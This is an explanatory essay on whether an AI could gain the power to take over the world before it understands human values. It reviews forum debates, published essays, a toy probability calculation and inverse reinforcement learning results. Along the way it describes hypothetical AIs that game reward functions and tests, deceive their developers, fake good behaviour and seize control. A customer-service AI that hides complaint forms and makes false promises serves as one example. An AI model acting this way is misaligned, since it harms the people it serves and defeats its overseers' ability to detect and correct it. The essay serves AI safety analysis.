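# Could an AI become able to take over the world before it understands human values?

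## The scenario and where it came from

In AI safety research, an alignment roadblock is the point at which developers can build a powerful AI but cannot make it pursue what they intend. Alignment means bringing an AI's aims into line with those of the people it works for. In the roadblock scenario, AI systems grow steadily more powerful while alignment methods lag behind, until the systems gain control of the world against people's will and people can no longer reverse it. Writers call this a takeover. Some find the scenario implausible because they think an AI able to outmanoeuvre humanity must have learned what humans value. Others think an AI could become that powerful first, or that learning what humans value would not help.

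Suppose a company trains an AI to run its customer service and scores it by how few complaints arrive. In testing, the AI closes the accounts of customers who complain. The developers penalise that, and the next version leaves the accounts alone but hides the complaints form. They penalise that too, and a third, more capable version talks angry customers out of complaining by making promises the company cannot keep. The developers can see that something is wrong but have no lasting fix. The AI may not understand what good customer service is, or it may understand but have been trained to minimise complaints anyway.

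### A reply on the EA Forum

The scenario's name comes from a comment on a 2017 post by Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The post, *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among the first groups to argue forcefully that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The research Dewey reviewed aims to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, including how a machine should form beliefs about a world that contains the machine itself, and how it should choose when other agents can predict its choice. Dewey gave the case for this research in three steps: past some level of AI capability, people will no longer be able to intervene; designers who lack a satisfying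 account of how an AI should reason will probably make many mistakes; and even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

Dewey himself gave the work about a 10% chance of helping significantly, even once mature. He had more hope for training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, partly because of an argument he quoted from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano argued that an AI needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that its users don't want it to kill them. He also argued that a roughly correct picture of their preferences is enough to make it ask before acting, and that their answers then improve the picture.

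Nate Soares of MIRI replied beneath the post and amended the third step. He thought that small mistakes early in a design can make the resulting systems extremely hard to align. He compared them with the early decision in the programming language C to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the front, which remains a major source of security holes decades later. But Soares did not expect a serious flaw to usually end in catastrophe. He thought the system would most likely fail to work, or be so obviously misaligned that the developers would see they must not deploy it. If a safety-conscious team's project failed, he thought it would probably be because the team hit one of two roadblocks. A capabilities roadblock would stop it from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. At an alignment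 roadblock, the team "can easily tell that the system is currently misaligned" but cannot work out how to align it in any reasonable time.

The careful team in this passage resembles what MIRI once hoped to be. A commenter on *What just happened*, an August 2026 retrospective of the field, recalls that MIRI planned for years to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small group. In July 2017, Soares listed difficulties that could make a leading team lose its head start, and the list was later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. *Brainstorm* concludes, more bleakly than the forum comment, that attempts to align systems as opaque as the state of the art would very likely fail, so a developer would need to have spent the preceding years steering towards kinds of AI that are easier to align.

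### Continuous takeoff

Two years later, Soares's words came up again in a discussion started by Matthew Barnett's essay on misconceptions about continuous takeoff. Barnett used the term to mean AI development that roughly matches what one would have predicted by extrapolating past progress, with no single project suddenly producing an AI much more competent than any before it.

A continuous takeoff can still be quick. An older usage classifies takeoffs by duration, counting minutes to days as fast and decades to centuries as slow, but continuity is a separate matter from speed. Barnett's example was the generative adversarial network, a kind of program that generates images. In 2014 these programs produced crude black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones, though each paper improved only a little on the one before. Continuous progress also doesn't rule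 out conquest. Rifles improved in small steps, and the nations that could manufacture them still had a large advantage over those that could not.

Commenters raised AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a difficult case because it does look like one project leaping ahead. One reply was that money explained the jump, since DeepMind had probably spent far more on Go than anyone else, and that gaps of that size should be rarer where the product is economically useful. That was a guess, and another commenter pointed out that very few groups were then aiming at AGI. *Continuity assumptions*, a June 2022 essay, ranks people's intuitions about whether AI progress will come in such leaps among the few main sources of disagreement about AI safety in general.

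Continuity matters for the alignment roadblock because it means weaker systems come first. If AI arrived in one leap, the abilities to persuade, hack, plan and judge what people want might all appear together, and developers would have no time to use one of them to manage the others. With gradual progress, these abilities appear in some order. If AI systems learned what people value well before they could overpower anyone, developers would have time to use that knowledge, but they would not if the dangerous abilities matured first. Barnett's definition allows either order, since abilities can develop at very different times within a smooth overall trend.

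*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a present that fits the continuous picture fairly well. Capabilities keep improving exponentially, and more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs are "fake" because they plot one writer's intuitions, so they are weak evidence. They do help show that the scenario could occur if alignment research merely improved too slowly, whereas the word "roadblock" suggests that it would have to stop.

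### The thread of October 2019

Because of this continuity, Barnett expected some AIs to try to turn against their developers and fail before any succeeded. Developers would shut those systems down, learn from what happened and patch the next generation. He expected the damage to be on the scale of a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista.

Several replies questioned whether seeing a failure would enable developers to fix it. One commenter asked for examples of alignment failures that would be easy to solve once developers could reproduce them, and thought that none of the research then under way dealt with such failures. The commenter instead pictured a team patching a bad reward function again and again while the system moves each time to the nearest strategy that the patches do not block, as the customer-service AI above does. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares also expects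 that once an AI's capabilities begin to carry over to domains far from its training, its alignment will fail to carry over with them. If so, patches that worked on weaker systems would be poor evidence about stronger ones.

Other participants worried about a world with many misaligned AIs, each too weak to take over alone, or about competition that rewards AIs for acting without checking with people. A commenter called Lanrian was less alarmed, arguing that if developers could already build superhuman AIs that were misaligned but could each be contained, and had robust tests for misalignment that needed few resources, then building an aligned one would probably be pretty easy.

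Somebody answered by quoting Soares's passage and adding a forecast. Take a project that is highly safety-conscious, focuses on alignment and has a lead of several years over less careful competitors. By default, the commenter wrote, it still fails, because its systems keep failing their tests and the team does not know how to fix the deep problems underneath. Doing so might mean throwing out years of work and starting again. From there the forecast branches:

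- The team loses its lead, and some other project destroys the world.
- The team decides that it has to ignore some of its tests, and moves ahead anyway.
- The team goes on applying local patches without understanding what generates the failures, until it or its system finds a loophole in the tests.

The commenter described how things go wrong by default, but did not call any of this inevitable, estimate its probability, or give a worked example.

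The last of these endings led to an exchange about tests. Lanrian had imagined a perfect detector of misalignment. The other commenter doubted that anyone could build tests robust to a superintelligence that was trying to game them, and thought confidence would have to come from understanding the system well enough to know that each part either lacks the power to game the tests or will definitely not try. Lanrian conceded that developers would learn little about how to design a safe agent if a perfect detector showed in advance that a certain kind of training would produce a misaligned one. But if they used the detector during training, Lanrian argued, developers could see when an AI went wrong, then rewind to that point or punish the step that caused it. Lanrian guessed that something like this would more likely work than not, as long as the AI could not fool the detector.

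On 14 October 2019 another participant, John Maxwell, asked whether anyone had argued for the alignment roadblock scenario. He said it sounded implausible because taking over the world is a harder problem than understanding human values. Maxwell had recently quoted the same passage from Soares in his essay *Three Stories for How AGI Comes Before FAI* (2019). FAI stands for friendly AI, by which Maxwell meant any superintelligent system that does a good job of helping humans.

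In that essay, Maxwell stated the burden of proof more exactly than anyone in the thread did. He wrote that a roadblock happens if friendly AI depends on some key safety insights that AGI does not need. Anyone who argues that such insights exist has to explain why the insights that suffice to create AGI would not also suffice to fix the failures seen in present systems or imagined in future ones, rather than just describe those failures. Maxwell sketched some ways AGI insights might not suffice. The safety insights might be a separate body of work that too few people pursue, or they might depend on AGI insights, so that serious safety research could begin only once the dangerous capability was at hand. He also distinguished the roadblock from what he called the security story, in which nobody notices the misalignment, much as nobody notices a hole in software until an attacker finds it.

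### Two versions of the scenario

Soares and the commenter who quoted him were describing a scenario in which developers can see that the system is misaligned but cannot fix it in time. Maxwell's objection of October 2019 concerns a different scenario, in which an AI could take over but does not understand human values.

A few months after the thread, *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures* (2020) worked out an extreme form of the repair version. It calls an AI design unfixable if the only remedy is to go far back and take another path to AGI, or if no safer path exists. It lists conditions under which people who knew of the danger would still fail to hold back: the code is public and runs on ordinary hardware; the arguments that the design is beyond repair are complex and uncertain; nobody has an easy, low-risk way to check whether a proposed fix works; and a safer design is many years off.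 Accidents could then grow worse while a few people kept trying to fix the design, believing that only a working version could bring the situation under control. The essay claims that nobody can rule out such a design, but does not show that one exists.

Its running example is an AI with an internal concept of what its overseer would want. Learning more about people and the world shifts this concept, and at some point the AI's goals may drift out of line with the behaviour its makers intended.

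So the ignorance version does not follow from the repair version, because developers might be unable to fix a system however much it knows. If anything, the original sources point towards a knowledgeable system. One of the foreseeable failures Soares listed in his exchange with Dewey is a system that has incentives to mislead its programmers, to the extent that it models their beliefs. An AI can also find a loophole in a team's tests more easily if it has a good human model, meaning whatever inside the AI lets it predict what people will believe, say and do.

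It also doesn't follow that an AI with a poor grasp of human values would do great harm. Christiano's argument suggests that it might not if it stops when told to and asks when in doubt.

The two versions are easy to confuse because Maxwell's essay also discusses missing knowledge, though there it is the developers who lack it. His comment under Barnett's post is about the AI's knowledge. The two can be connected, because if developers could extract what the AI understands about people and build its goals from that, the AI's knowledge would make up for what they lack. Maxwell's objection is therefore a problem for the repair version only if this transfer works in time.

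### What a con artist knows

A man phones an elderly widow, pretends to be her grandson and asks for bail money. He may be reading from a script that has worked on other people. If so, he can predict what she will say and do, perhaps very accurately, without much idea of why.

A better con artist knows that the woman he is calling would give up almost anything to keep her grandson safe, that she hates debt, and that she would be ashamed to tell her daughter about the call. This is value knowledge, the ability to tell what people would judge good or bad, whether or not one acts on it. He may have more of it than her daughter does, and it makes him more dangerous because his motivation is to get her savings. An AI's motivation is what its behaviour in fact aims at, as distinct from what it knows. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* states the general principle, which it calls orthogonality, that intelligence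 can in principle serve any compact goal. An AI could therefore have value knowledge without good aims, but how often training would produce such an AI is a separate question.

Suppose the widow's bank wants to protect her. It needs a rule that its computers can apply to each payment, ranking a gift to the real grandson first, leaving the money where it is second, and a transfer to a stranger last. Value identification means obtaining a usable function or procedure that ranks outcomes as people would. The con artist could help a great deal, since he knows what the widow cares about. But the knowledge is in his head, he has no reason to share it honestly, and the bank would struggle to check his answers.

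The bank might instead let its software infer what she wants from her past payments and the ones she later disputed. This would be value learning, in which an AI works out what people want from data instead of receiving a written list. Her record would be hard to interpret, because she sent the money willingly on the day of the call.

A language model is an AI that first learns to predict human text and then, through further training, to follow instructions and do tasks. Its developers are in something like the bank's position. They can see that the system predicts people well, but they still have to find out whether it also knows what people value, whether they can extract that knowledge in a usable form, and whether its behaviour aims at what people value. Maxwell's objection is that an AI able to talk its way past its keepers would have components that "could be used for a value learning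 system". The objection does not address the AI's motivation.

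## The argument that a system able to take over must understand people

Maxwell's objection was one paragraph in a comment thread, and it runs several claims together. Written out in steps, it has three premises:

1. Taking over the world is harder than understanding human values.
2. An AI that could take over would need a deep human model. Maxwell's example was an AI that talks its way out of a "box", an isolated computer whose keepers mean to keep it there.
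3. The low-level parts that make such a model work so well could also go into a value learning system.

If all three hold, Maxwell would conclude that an AI will understand human values before it is able to take over, so it would not take over in ignorance of them.

The ability to take over could arrive first even though it seems clearly the harder task, because the order depends on what developers work on, what data they have and how well each task suits a machine. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and two decades later robots still struggled to fold laundry, which most adults find much easier. Barnett agreed with Maxwell and added as a reason that anyone trying to take over has to beat everyone who wants to stop them, possibly including other AIs. But he also saw a difficulty, which was that people who were not superhuman have taken over large parts of the world. He counted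 every world leader as an example, though he thought it would be unusual for someone to take over while everybody else was opposed. Leaders succeed because other people go along with them, so their example mostly supports the claim that conquest takes an understanding of people.

Whether an AI would need that understanding is an empirical matter that depends on how much persuasion a takeover requires and how deeply an AI must understand people to persuade them. Some routes to power may involve little persuasion. Another participant in the thread noted that the best human hacker can't run a cyberwar alone, but that 100,000 copies of that hacker could find enough unknown security holes to break into all the important computer systems. Persuasion itself may not require deep understanding either, as the phone fraudster with a script suggests, and trials with human subjects can test whether it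 does.

The claim about shared parts is partly mathematical, because it depends on whether anyone can infer values from a model of a human at all, and partly a question of engineering. In a 2008 discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave a reason to doubt it. He argued that an unfriendly AI that still has to deal with people would naturally learn to recognize what humans approve of, because it needs to know what will make them leave it alone. But that category includes bribes, lies and appeals to religious authority. Such an AI would model how a particular person reasons today, with the facts that person has. It would have no use for what the same person would approve of after learning the truth and thinking for a long time, because the person will never get the chance to do that.

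Maxwell can answer that he meant the parts, not the finished model. The parts that let an AI understand people in general might also learn their considered values if someone trained them to. This is more plausible, but it requires developers to get hold of those parts and use them this way before the AI uses them for something else.

### Understanding as part of intelligence

The argument is older than Maxwell's comment. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, once proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that the resulting superintelligence would fill space with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and it would not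 mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person. Like Maxwell, he assumed that the easier ability would be ready by the time the harder one was.

*Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), an essay by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, also discusses the smiley faces, along with an AI that floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that makes people happy by putting them all on dopamine drips. Pinker calls such stories "self-refuting" because they depend on designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also depend on an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but misunderstands what its makers meant. In his view, intelligence consists of the ability to weigh conflicting goals and work out what a speaker intends, so these are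 not extras that engineers might forget to install.

If Pinker is only defining "intelligence", then a system that found security holes and designed weapons but misread its instructions would not count as intelligent, but it would still be dangerous. He also needs to claim that a system with those dangerous abilities would in practice understand its instructions, and another part of his essay makes that doubtful. There he describes intelligence as a "contraption of gadgets", separate pieces of know-how for separate domains, and says that programmers may give a computer some of them and not others. If understanding what people intend is one of these gadgets, a system could gain it after the abilities that make it dangerous.

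Pinker also argues that intelligence is separate from goals. He uses this to counter the fear that an intelligent machine would want to dominate, which he thinks people wrongly infer from humans, who evolved by competing. But by the same reasoning, intelligence wouldn't make a machine want to do what the person instructing it meant.

In support, he described the AI of 2019 as a set of idiot savants, confined to problems that need no abstract or stepwise reasoning, but this is no longer true of AI. His remark that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat" is more useful to Maxwell. An AI that needs people to build its processors, run its power supply and give it robots has to get their cooperation, although it might be able to do that by paying them, which doesn't take much insight.

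The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals. In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022), she complains that people who worry about alignment imagine a machine that surpasses us at every cognitive task but lacks common sense. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone could insert goals. In humans, at least, intelligence is closely tied to values, a sense of self and culture. She expects a generally intelligent AI to develop its goals through something like an upbringing.

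Pinker and Mitchell both find the idea of a literal-minded superintelligence absurd, but for incompatible reasons. Hers is less reassuring, because if nobody can easily insert goals into a general intelligence, its developers can't easily correct its goals either. She also thought in 2022 that getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts was still the most important open problem in AI, and she doubted that the methods that had used human feedback to teach robots backflips would also work for kindness. Her view implies that a machine without that grasp would not be generally intelligent, but it leaves open how much harm a less general machine could do.

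Kaj Sotala, from the opposite camp, has also weakened his position. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), he says that he and MIRI used to make a very strong claim about how hard it is to give an AI human values, and that he is no longer sure it was justified. He now defends only the weaker claim that human values are harder to "correctly learn and internalize" than most other concepts, and that this might lead otherwise intelligent systems to act against them. Maxwell could accept all of that, because a concept can be harder to learn than most others and still be easier than taking over the world. "Internalize" also covers both knowing what people value and being motivated by it, and an AI could find only one of these hard.

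### Building abilities and goals together

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Garfinkel, who was more interested in how engineers work than in what intelligence is, thought that making AI systems capable and giving them the right goals are likely to go together.

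The makers of a household robot might score it by how few objects lie on the floor, and it would learn to throw everything away. They couldn't sell that robot, and they couldn't finish it without finding a better way to convey what a tidy house is. The same work would improve both the robot and its goals, so they would not end up with a capable robot that had bad goals.

This works when a wrong goal makes the product visibly worse, but not when the goal produces bad results only in situations the developers can't test. The customer-service AI that charms people out of complaining would look like a success for months.

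Garfinkel also responded to the point, stressed by Bostrom and others, that many possible AI designs would behave destructively. He replied that this is weak evidence about which designs engineers will end up with, since they don't pick at random. He also thought it plausible that an AI that acquires a wrong goal during training is just not yet sophisticated enough to represent the right one, in which case more training might correct it. Here he goes further than Maxwell, because he suggests that better understanding might also improve the AI's motivation. But better understanding could also make its motivation worse, since a more sophisticated system can distinguish what its developers want from what they actually reward.

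People who find the classic case convincing needn't treat any of this as a refutation. The orthogonality principle, on which Bostrom also relies, may be true. But to get from that principle to a catastrophe, they also have to show that the methods people actually use to build AI tend to produce a dangerous combination of intelligence and goals, and Garfinkel objects that they hadn't shown this.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who largely agreed with Garfinkel, explained his optimism in his Alignment Newsletter. His main reason was that people will see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He put the chance that AI causes no existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra work by longtermists, people who give special weight to the far future. He also expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they improve, because they would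 start using the concepts humans use. Only much stronger systems would find better concepts that are alien to humans, and by then people should be delegating oversight to the AIs they already understand.

Most of this depends on AI progressing gradually. If it came in a leap, Shah put the chance of doom at 70%, though he said he was really confused about what that world would look like and was much less sure of this number than of his others. He thought machine learning researchers would actually solve the problems they notice, and expected pessimists to disagree, predicting a "bandaid fix" that stops working on stronger systems. He did not know why people's intuitions differed on this. A commenter sided with the pessimists, describing a strong culture in machine learning of applying random fixes until something looks as if it works. Shah wrote in his summary of Christiano's interview, in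 the same issue, that MIRI similarly expects trial and error to yield only solutions that appear to work.

Shah's argument is mainly about the repair version, since he is predicting what developers will do once they see a failure. His optimism doesn't depend on AI knowing human values. Adam Gleave, another researcher in that issue, listed getting information about what humans actually want as one of the technical problems to solve before AGI. Shah was less worried about that than about how to create an AI that is trying to do what you want.

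### Knowing and caring

Six years before Maxwell's comment, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote what became a standard reply to arguments of this kind. His essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) begins with a man who summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that a superintelligence couldn't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to do what he asked, and that it can't have hated him, because nobody built it to. He concludes that the disaster is impossible. Safety then looks easy to him, because an AI that doesn't understand "Be friendly" is too dumb to hurt anyone, and an AI that does understand it only needs to be told to be friendly.

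This argument leaves out an AI that understands what people want and is indifferent to it. Bensinger distinguishes the AI's map, which is its picture of the world, from its utility function, which is the ranking of outcomes that it acts on. Superintelligence implies that the map can include your values, but it implies nothing about the ranking. Such an AI could predict that its programmers would be horrified by what it was doing and carry on anyway, as a con artist does.

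Bensinger accepts Maxwell's conclusion, and the genie in his essay understands people by the time it is dangerous. He argues that people should stop taking comfort from this, not that an AI would still be ignorant of human values at the moment of takeover.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher whose article on "dumb superintelligence" the essay had criticized, objected in the comments that it wrongly attributed to him the claim that an AI too dumb to understand friendliness is too dumb to be dangerous. His complaint was that people imagine an inconsistent AI, one that pursues "make humans happy" by doing something every human on the planet begs it not to do, yet outwits all of them when they try to unplug it. He asked why anyone would expect an AI whose reasoning is that incoherent in one domain to be brilliant in all the others. He thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed that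 an AI could be both.

His challenge is a good one against an AI that tries to carry out an English instruction and misunderstands it. The AI in Bensinger's case instead raises the value of a formula that its programmers hoped would stand for happiness. It can know that people mean something else by the word and still pursue the formula without contradiction. Which of the two is right about real systems depends on whether developers give an AI its goals as a formula or in words that it interprets for itself.

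### When an AI's goals are set

One might still hope to use the AI's understanding to fix its goals. Bensinger's answer is about timing. He pictures developers who build a "seed", a modest AI that rewrites its own code until it becomes superintelligent. When they write the seed's utility function, they don't fully understand human values, and the seed understands them even less. The superintelligence that grows out of it will understand them very well. By then, though, it is already acting on what the programmers wrote, and it has no reason to replace that with something they would have preferred. The argument runs as follows:

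1. An AI's goals are set while neither it nor its makers can say exactly what people value.
2. The AI later becomes capable enough to work that out.
3. It judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has.
4. So what it learns about people's values does not change what it aims at.

Bensinger argues that programmers can't simply tell a seed AI to become friendly once it is smart enough to know what that means, because they would have to code that instruction too, and the seed can't yet interpret the word "friendly". They would have to supply signs by which to recognise friendliness, and an error in those signs would carry through to the superintelligence. Telling the seed to start understanding what people mean has the same problem. He adds that programming an AI to grasp the meaning of "Be friendly" may be at least as hard as programming the friendliness directly, because meaning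 could turn out to be thousands of unrelated problems.

The essay also explains why the seed might lack value knowledge despite being good at other things. Many people can rewrite software, but nobody can work out what humanity truly prefers, which is a different skill. Far more researchers work on AI in general than on making it safe. Intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so short-sighted developers have a reason to build it. It is also easier to reward a machine for being cleverer than for giving better answers to ethical dilemmas, because nobody can mark those answers reliably.

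These are reasons to expect an AI to become powerful before it understands human values, but they apply to the period in which its goals take shape. In the takeover debate, "before" can therefore mean before the AI's goals form or before it is able to take over. An AI may understand human values before it can take over, but too late to affect its goals. Even if Maxwell's premises are all true, they only rule out an AI that is able to take over and still doesn't understand human values.

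### Language models learn the concepts first

Nobody built the seed AI that Bensinger described. Language models are first trained on human text, a stage called pre-training, so they already have some concept of helpfulness, harm and honesty before their developers start shaping their behaviour. The first step of the timing argument is therefore at least partly false for these systems.

Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs built with current methods will end up with strange, inhuman drives. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured genes that spread but produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith replies that natural selection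 could not have made humans aim at genetic fitness, because no human had the concept until quite recently, whereas a language model being trained to be honest already has the concept of honesty. He grants that a model can know what honesty is without being moved by it, and mentions Bensinger's genie. But he claims that a concept is more likely to end up structuring the model's motivation if the model has it early.

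He has some evidence of varying strength. Quite basic training on human ratings has made models behave in fairly human-like and cooperative ways, and this good behaviour carries over reasonably well to situations unlike those in training. Researchers who look inside the models often find representations that people can recognise, although he notes that these findings are subject to serious selection effects. He also complains that worried people treat incidents like the Bing chatbot Sydney's bad behaviour towards its users as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many uneventful conversations as a sign that it is easy.

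Developers now routinely do something similar to what Bensinger thought too difficult with a seed AI. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, they write principles in plain English, and the model uses its own understanding of them to criticise and revise its answers. The developers then train the model on the results, so part of its knowledge of ethics changes how it acts. This does not refute Bensinger, who said that developers must somehow make the AI care and never said that they couldn't use its knowledge to do so. But it shows that they can give the instruction in plain English instead of guessing at a formula.

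Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, draws a stronger conclusion about the language model GPT-4. He thinks it is logically possible that GPT-4 merely understands or predicts human morality without caring about it, but he finds a simpler explanation more plausible: alignment generalises well, as many other properties of trained models do. This is a reasonable judgement about GPT-4, but it carries less weight for an AI that could gain a great deal by acting differently, because GPT-4 rarely had anything to gain from doing so.

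Defenders of the timing argument have adjusted it. In a 2022 discussion, one of them admitted that AIs had become surprisingly good at picking up fuzzy human concepts while they were still incompetent at much else. He now saw the question as whether developers will still be able to shape an AI's goals by the time it almost fully understands what people mean by goodness. He doubted it, because people's values change when they reflect on them, and even a very smart human can't say where that reflection would end. On this account, an AI's goals form while its concept of goodness is still rough, and the concept improves only after it is too late to use it to shape those goals.

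How much that matters depends on how exact the concept has to be. Carlsmith accepts that an AI with enormous power and slightly wrong long-term goals could produce a world that is worthless by human standards. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, rather than AIs that pursue long-term goals without limit, and he thinks this approach tolerates more error. He compares an AI motivated by honesty with one motivated by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI could still be safe, provided the two concepts agree in situations where lying would help it gain power. Honest people also differ over odd hypothetical cases. In his view, rejecting dishonest options is more like picking out photographs of cats than like producing the most cat-like image possible, and a somewhat odd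 concept of a cat is usually good enough for picking them out.

The argument is helpful, but it assumes that the AI isn't faking good behavior to mislead its developers. Carlsmith acknowledges this assumption and treats such deception separately. He also thinks it quite plausible that the motivations of current systems would look alien if we understood them, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power.

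There is also a timing problem, which would remain even if every system involved had understood human values from early in training. According to the book's online material, quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them or resist correction, and the alignment then has to hold in the different conditions afterwards. An AI might attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success because it expects stronger AIs to come along later, and a failed attempt would give developers some warning. But according to the passage, an AI being able to take over with 95% confidence would still be a significantly new situation. This directly challenges Shah's account, in which developers learn from weaker systems.

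### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers help to show how much each of Maxwell's premises contributes. Suppose an AI has just become able to take over. Let *r* be the chance that the first route that works needs no deep human model. Let *u*₁ be the chance that the AI still doesn't understand human values if its route needs no such model, and *u*₂ the chance that it doesn't if its route does need one. The probability that it can take over without understanding human values is then

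P = *r*·*u*₁ + (1 − *r*)·*u*₂

If *r* is 0.3, *u*₁ is 0.2 and *u*₂ is 0.02, the first term is 0.06 and the second is 0.014, so P is 7.4%. About four fifths of that comes from the cases where takeover needs no deep model of people. A critic who was certain that every route to takeover requires such a model would set *r* to zero, and P would fall to 2%.

Pre-training on human text changes *u*₁, because a language model learns about people from that text whether or not it would need to understand them to take power. If this lowers *u*₁ to 0.02 and *r* stays at 0.3, P is again 2%.

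| Case | *r* | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding comes mainly from needing it | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 7.4% |
| The same, but most routes need no human model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 16.4% |
| The AI learns about people from text anyway | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |
| The same, but most routes need no human model | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |

In the last two rows, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are equal, so *r* drops out of the formula and it makes no difference whether takeover requires a model of humans. Maxwell could therefore be wrong about what takeover requires and still be right that the AI would understand human values. But if an AI were trained mostly on something other than human text, such as computer code or simulated physics, *u*₁ could stay high, and the result would depend heavily on *r*. None of these inputs has been measured, and understanding human values is a matter of degree,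 as the dispute over reflection shows. A stricter standard for understanding would raise both *u*₁ and *u*₂.

The calculation also leaves out motivation. P is the chance that an AI with the power to take over lacks knowledge of human values, not the chance that it takes over. Such an AI might never use its power. If P is 2%, the other 98% of AIs with that power do understand human values. If 5% of those would use their power against people, they would add 4.9 percentage points to the risk, more than twice the 2 points that the AIs without this knowledge would add if all of them attacked.

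Carlsmith's earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists the conditions an AI's motivation must meet for the standard story to apply. One is that part of that motivation must focus on causing certain outcomes in the world, since power is useful for causing outcomes. His 2025 essay adds the factors that would determine whether such an AI attempts a takeover: how content it is with its best cooperative option, how averse it is to the steps a takeover would involve, how much it minds failing, and how much it wants what power would bring. Knowing what people value does not determine any of these. Carlsmith points out that, by the logic of the classic argument, even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would take over, because it could then achieve them more fully.

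## Formal results on inferring values from behaviour

Maxwell's third premise was that the parts an AI uses to predict people could also be used in a value learning system. The field of inverse reinforcement learning addresses whether anyone could work out what people value from a perfect prediction of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it.

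Inferring values from behaviour can be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and researchers usually narrow them down by assuming that people choose rationally, with some random error. This assumption is reasonable for drivers going home, but not for a widow tricked into sending bail money to a stranger, because it implies that she wanted him to have the money.

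### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which contains what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her good sense, biases and mistakes. Her policy *π* lists what she does in every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = *π*. They generously assume that the observer already knows *π* exactly, so there is nothing more to learn by watching her.

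Take a man who always picks tea over coffee. At least three pairs fit:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How he chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | +1 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Tea |
| Perverse coffee-lover | −1 | +1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Coffee |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Either |

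Further observation of a man who orders tea doesn't settle whether he loves tea, loves coffee but perversely acts against his own preferences, or orders tea out of habit. If tea costs extra and he still buys it, he may think it is worth the money, he may be perversely paying more for the drink he likes less, or he may not have looked at the price. If he tells the waiter that he loves tea, he may mean it, or he may be a perverse coffee-lover who says so because it gets him tea.

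The general theorem is that for any policy *π* and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that ignores *R* and always outputs *π*. Behaviour alone therefore does not rule out any reward function.

The helper can't avoid this problem by choosing at random either. Suppose it brings tea with probability *q*. If the man loves tea, the average reward is 2*q* − 1, which falls short of the best possible reward by 2 − 2*q*. If he secretly loves coffee, the shortfall is 2*q*. Whatever *q* is, at least one of these shortfalls is 1 or more, which is half the worst possible shortfall of 2. More generally, whatever an AI does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest one possible. Mindermann and Armstrong take this general result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

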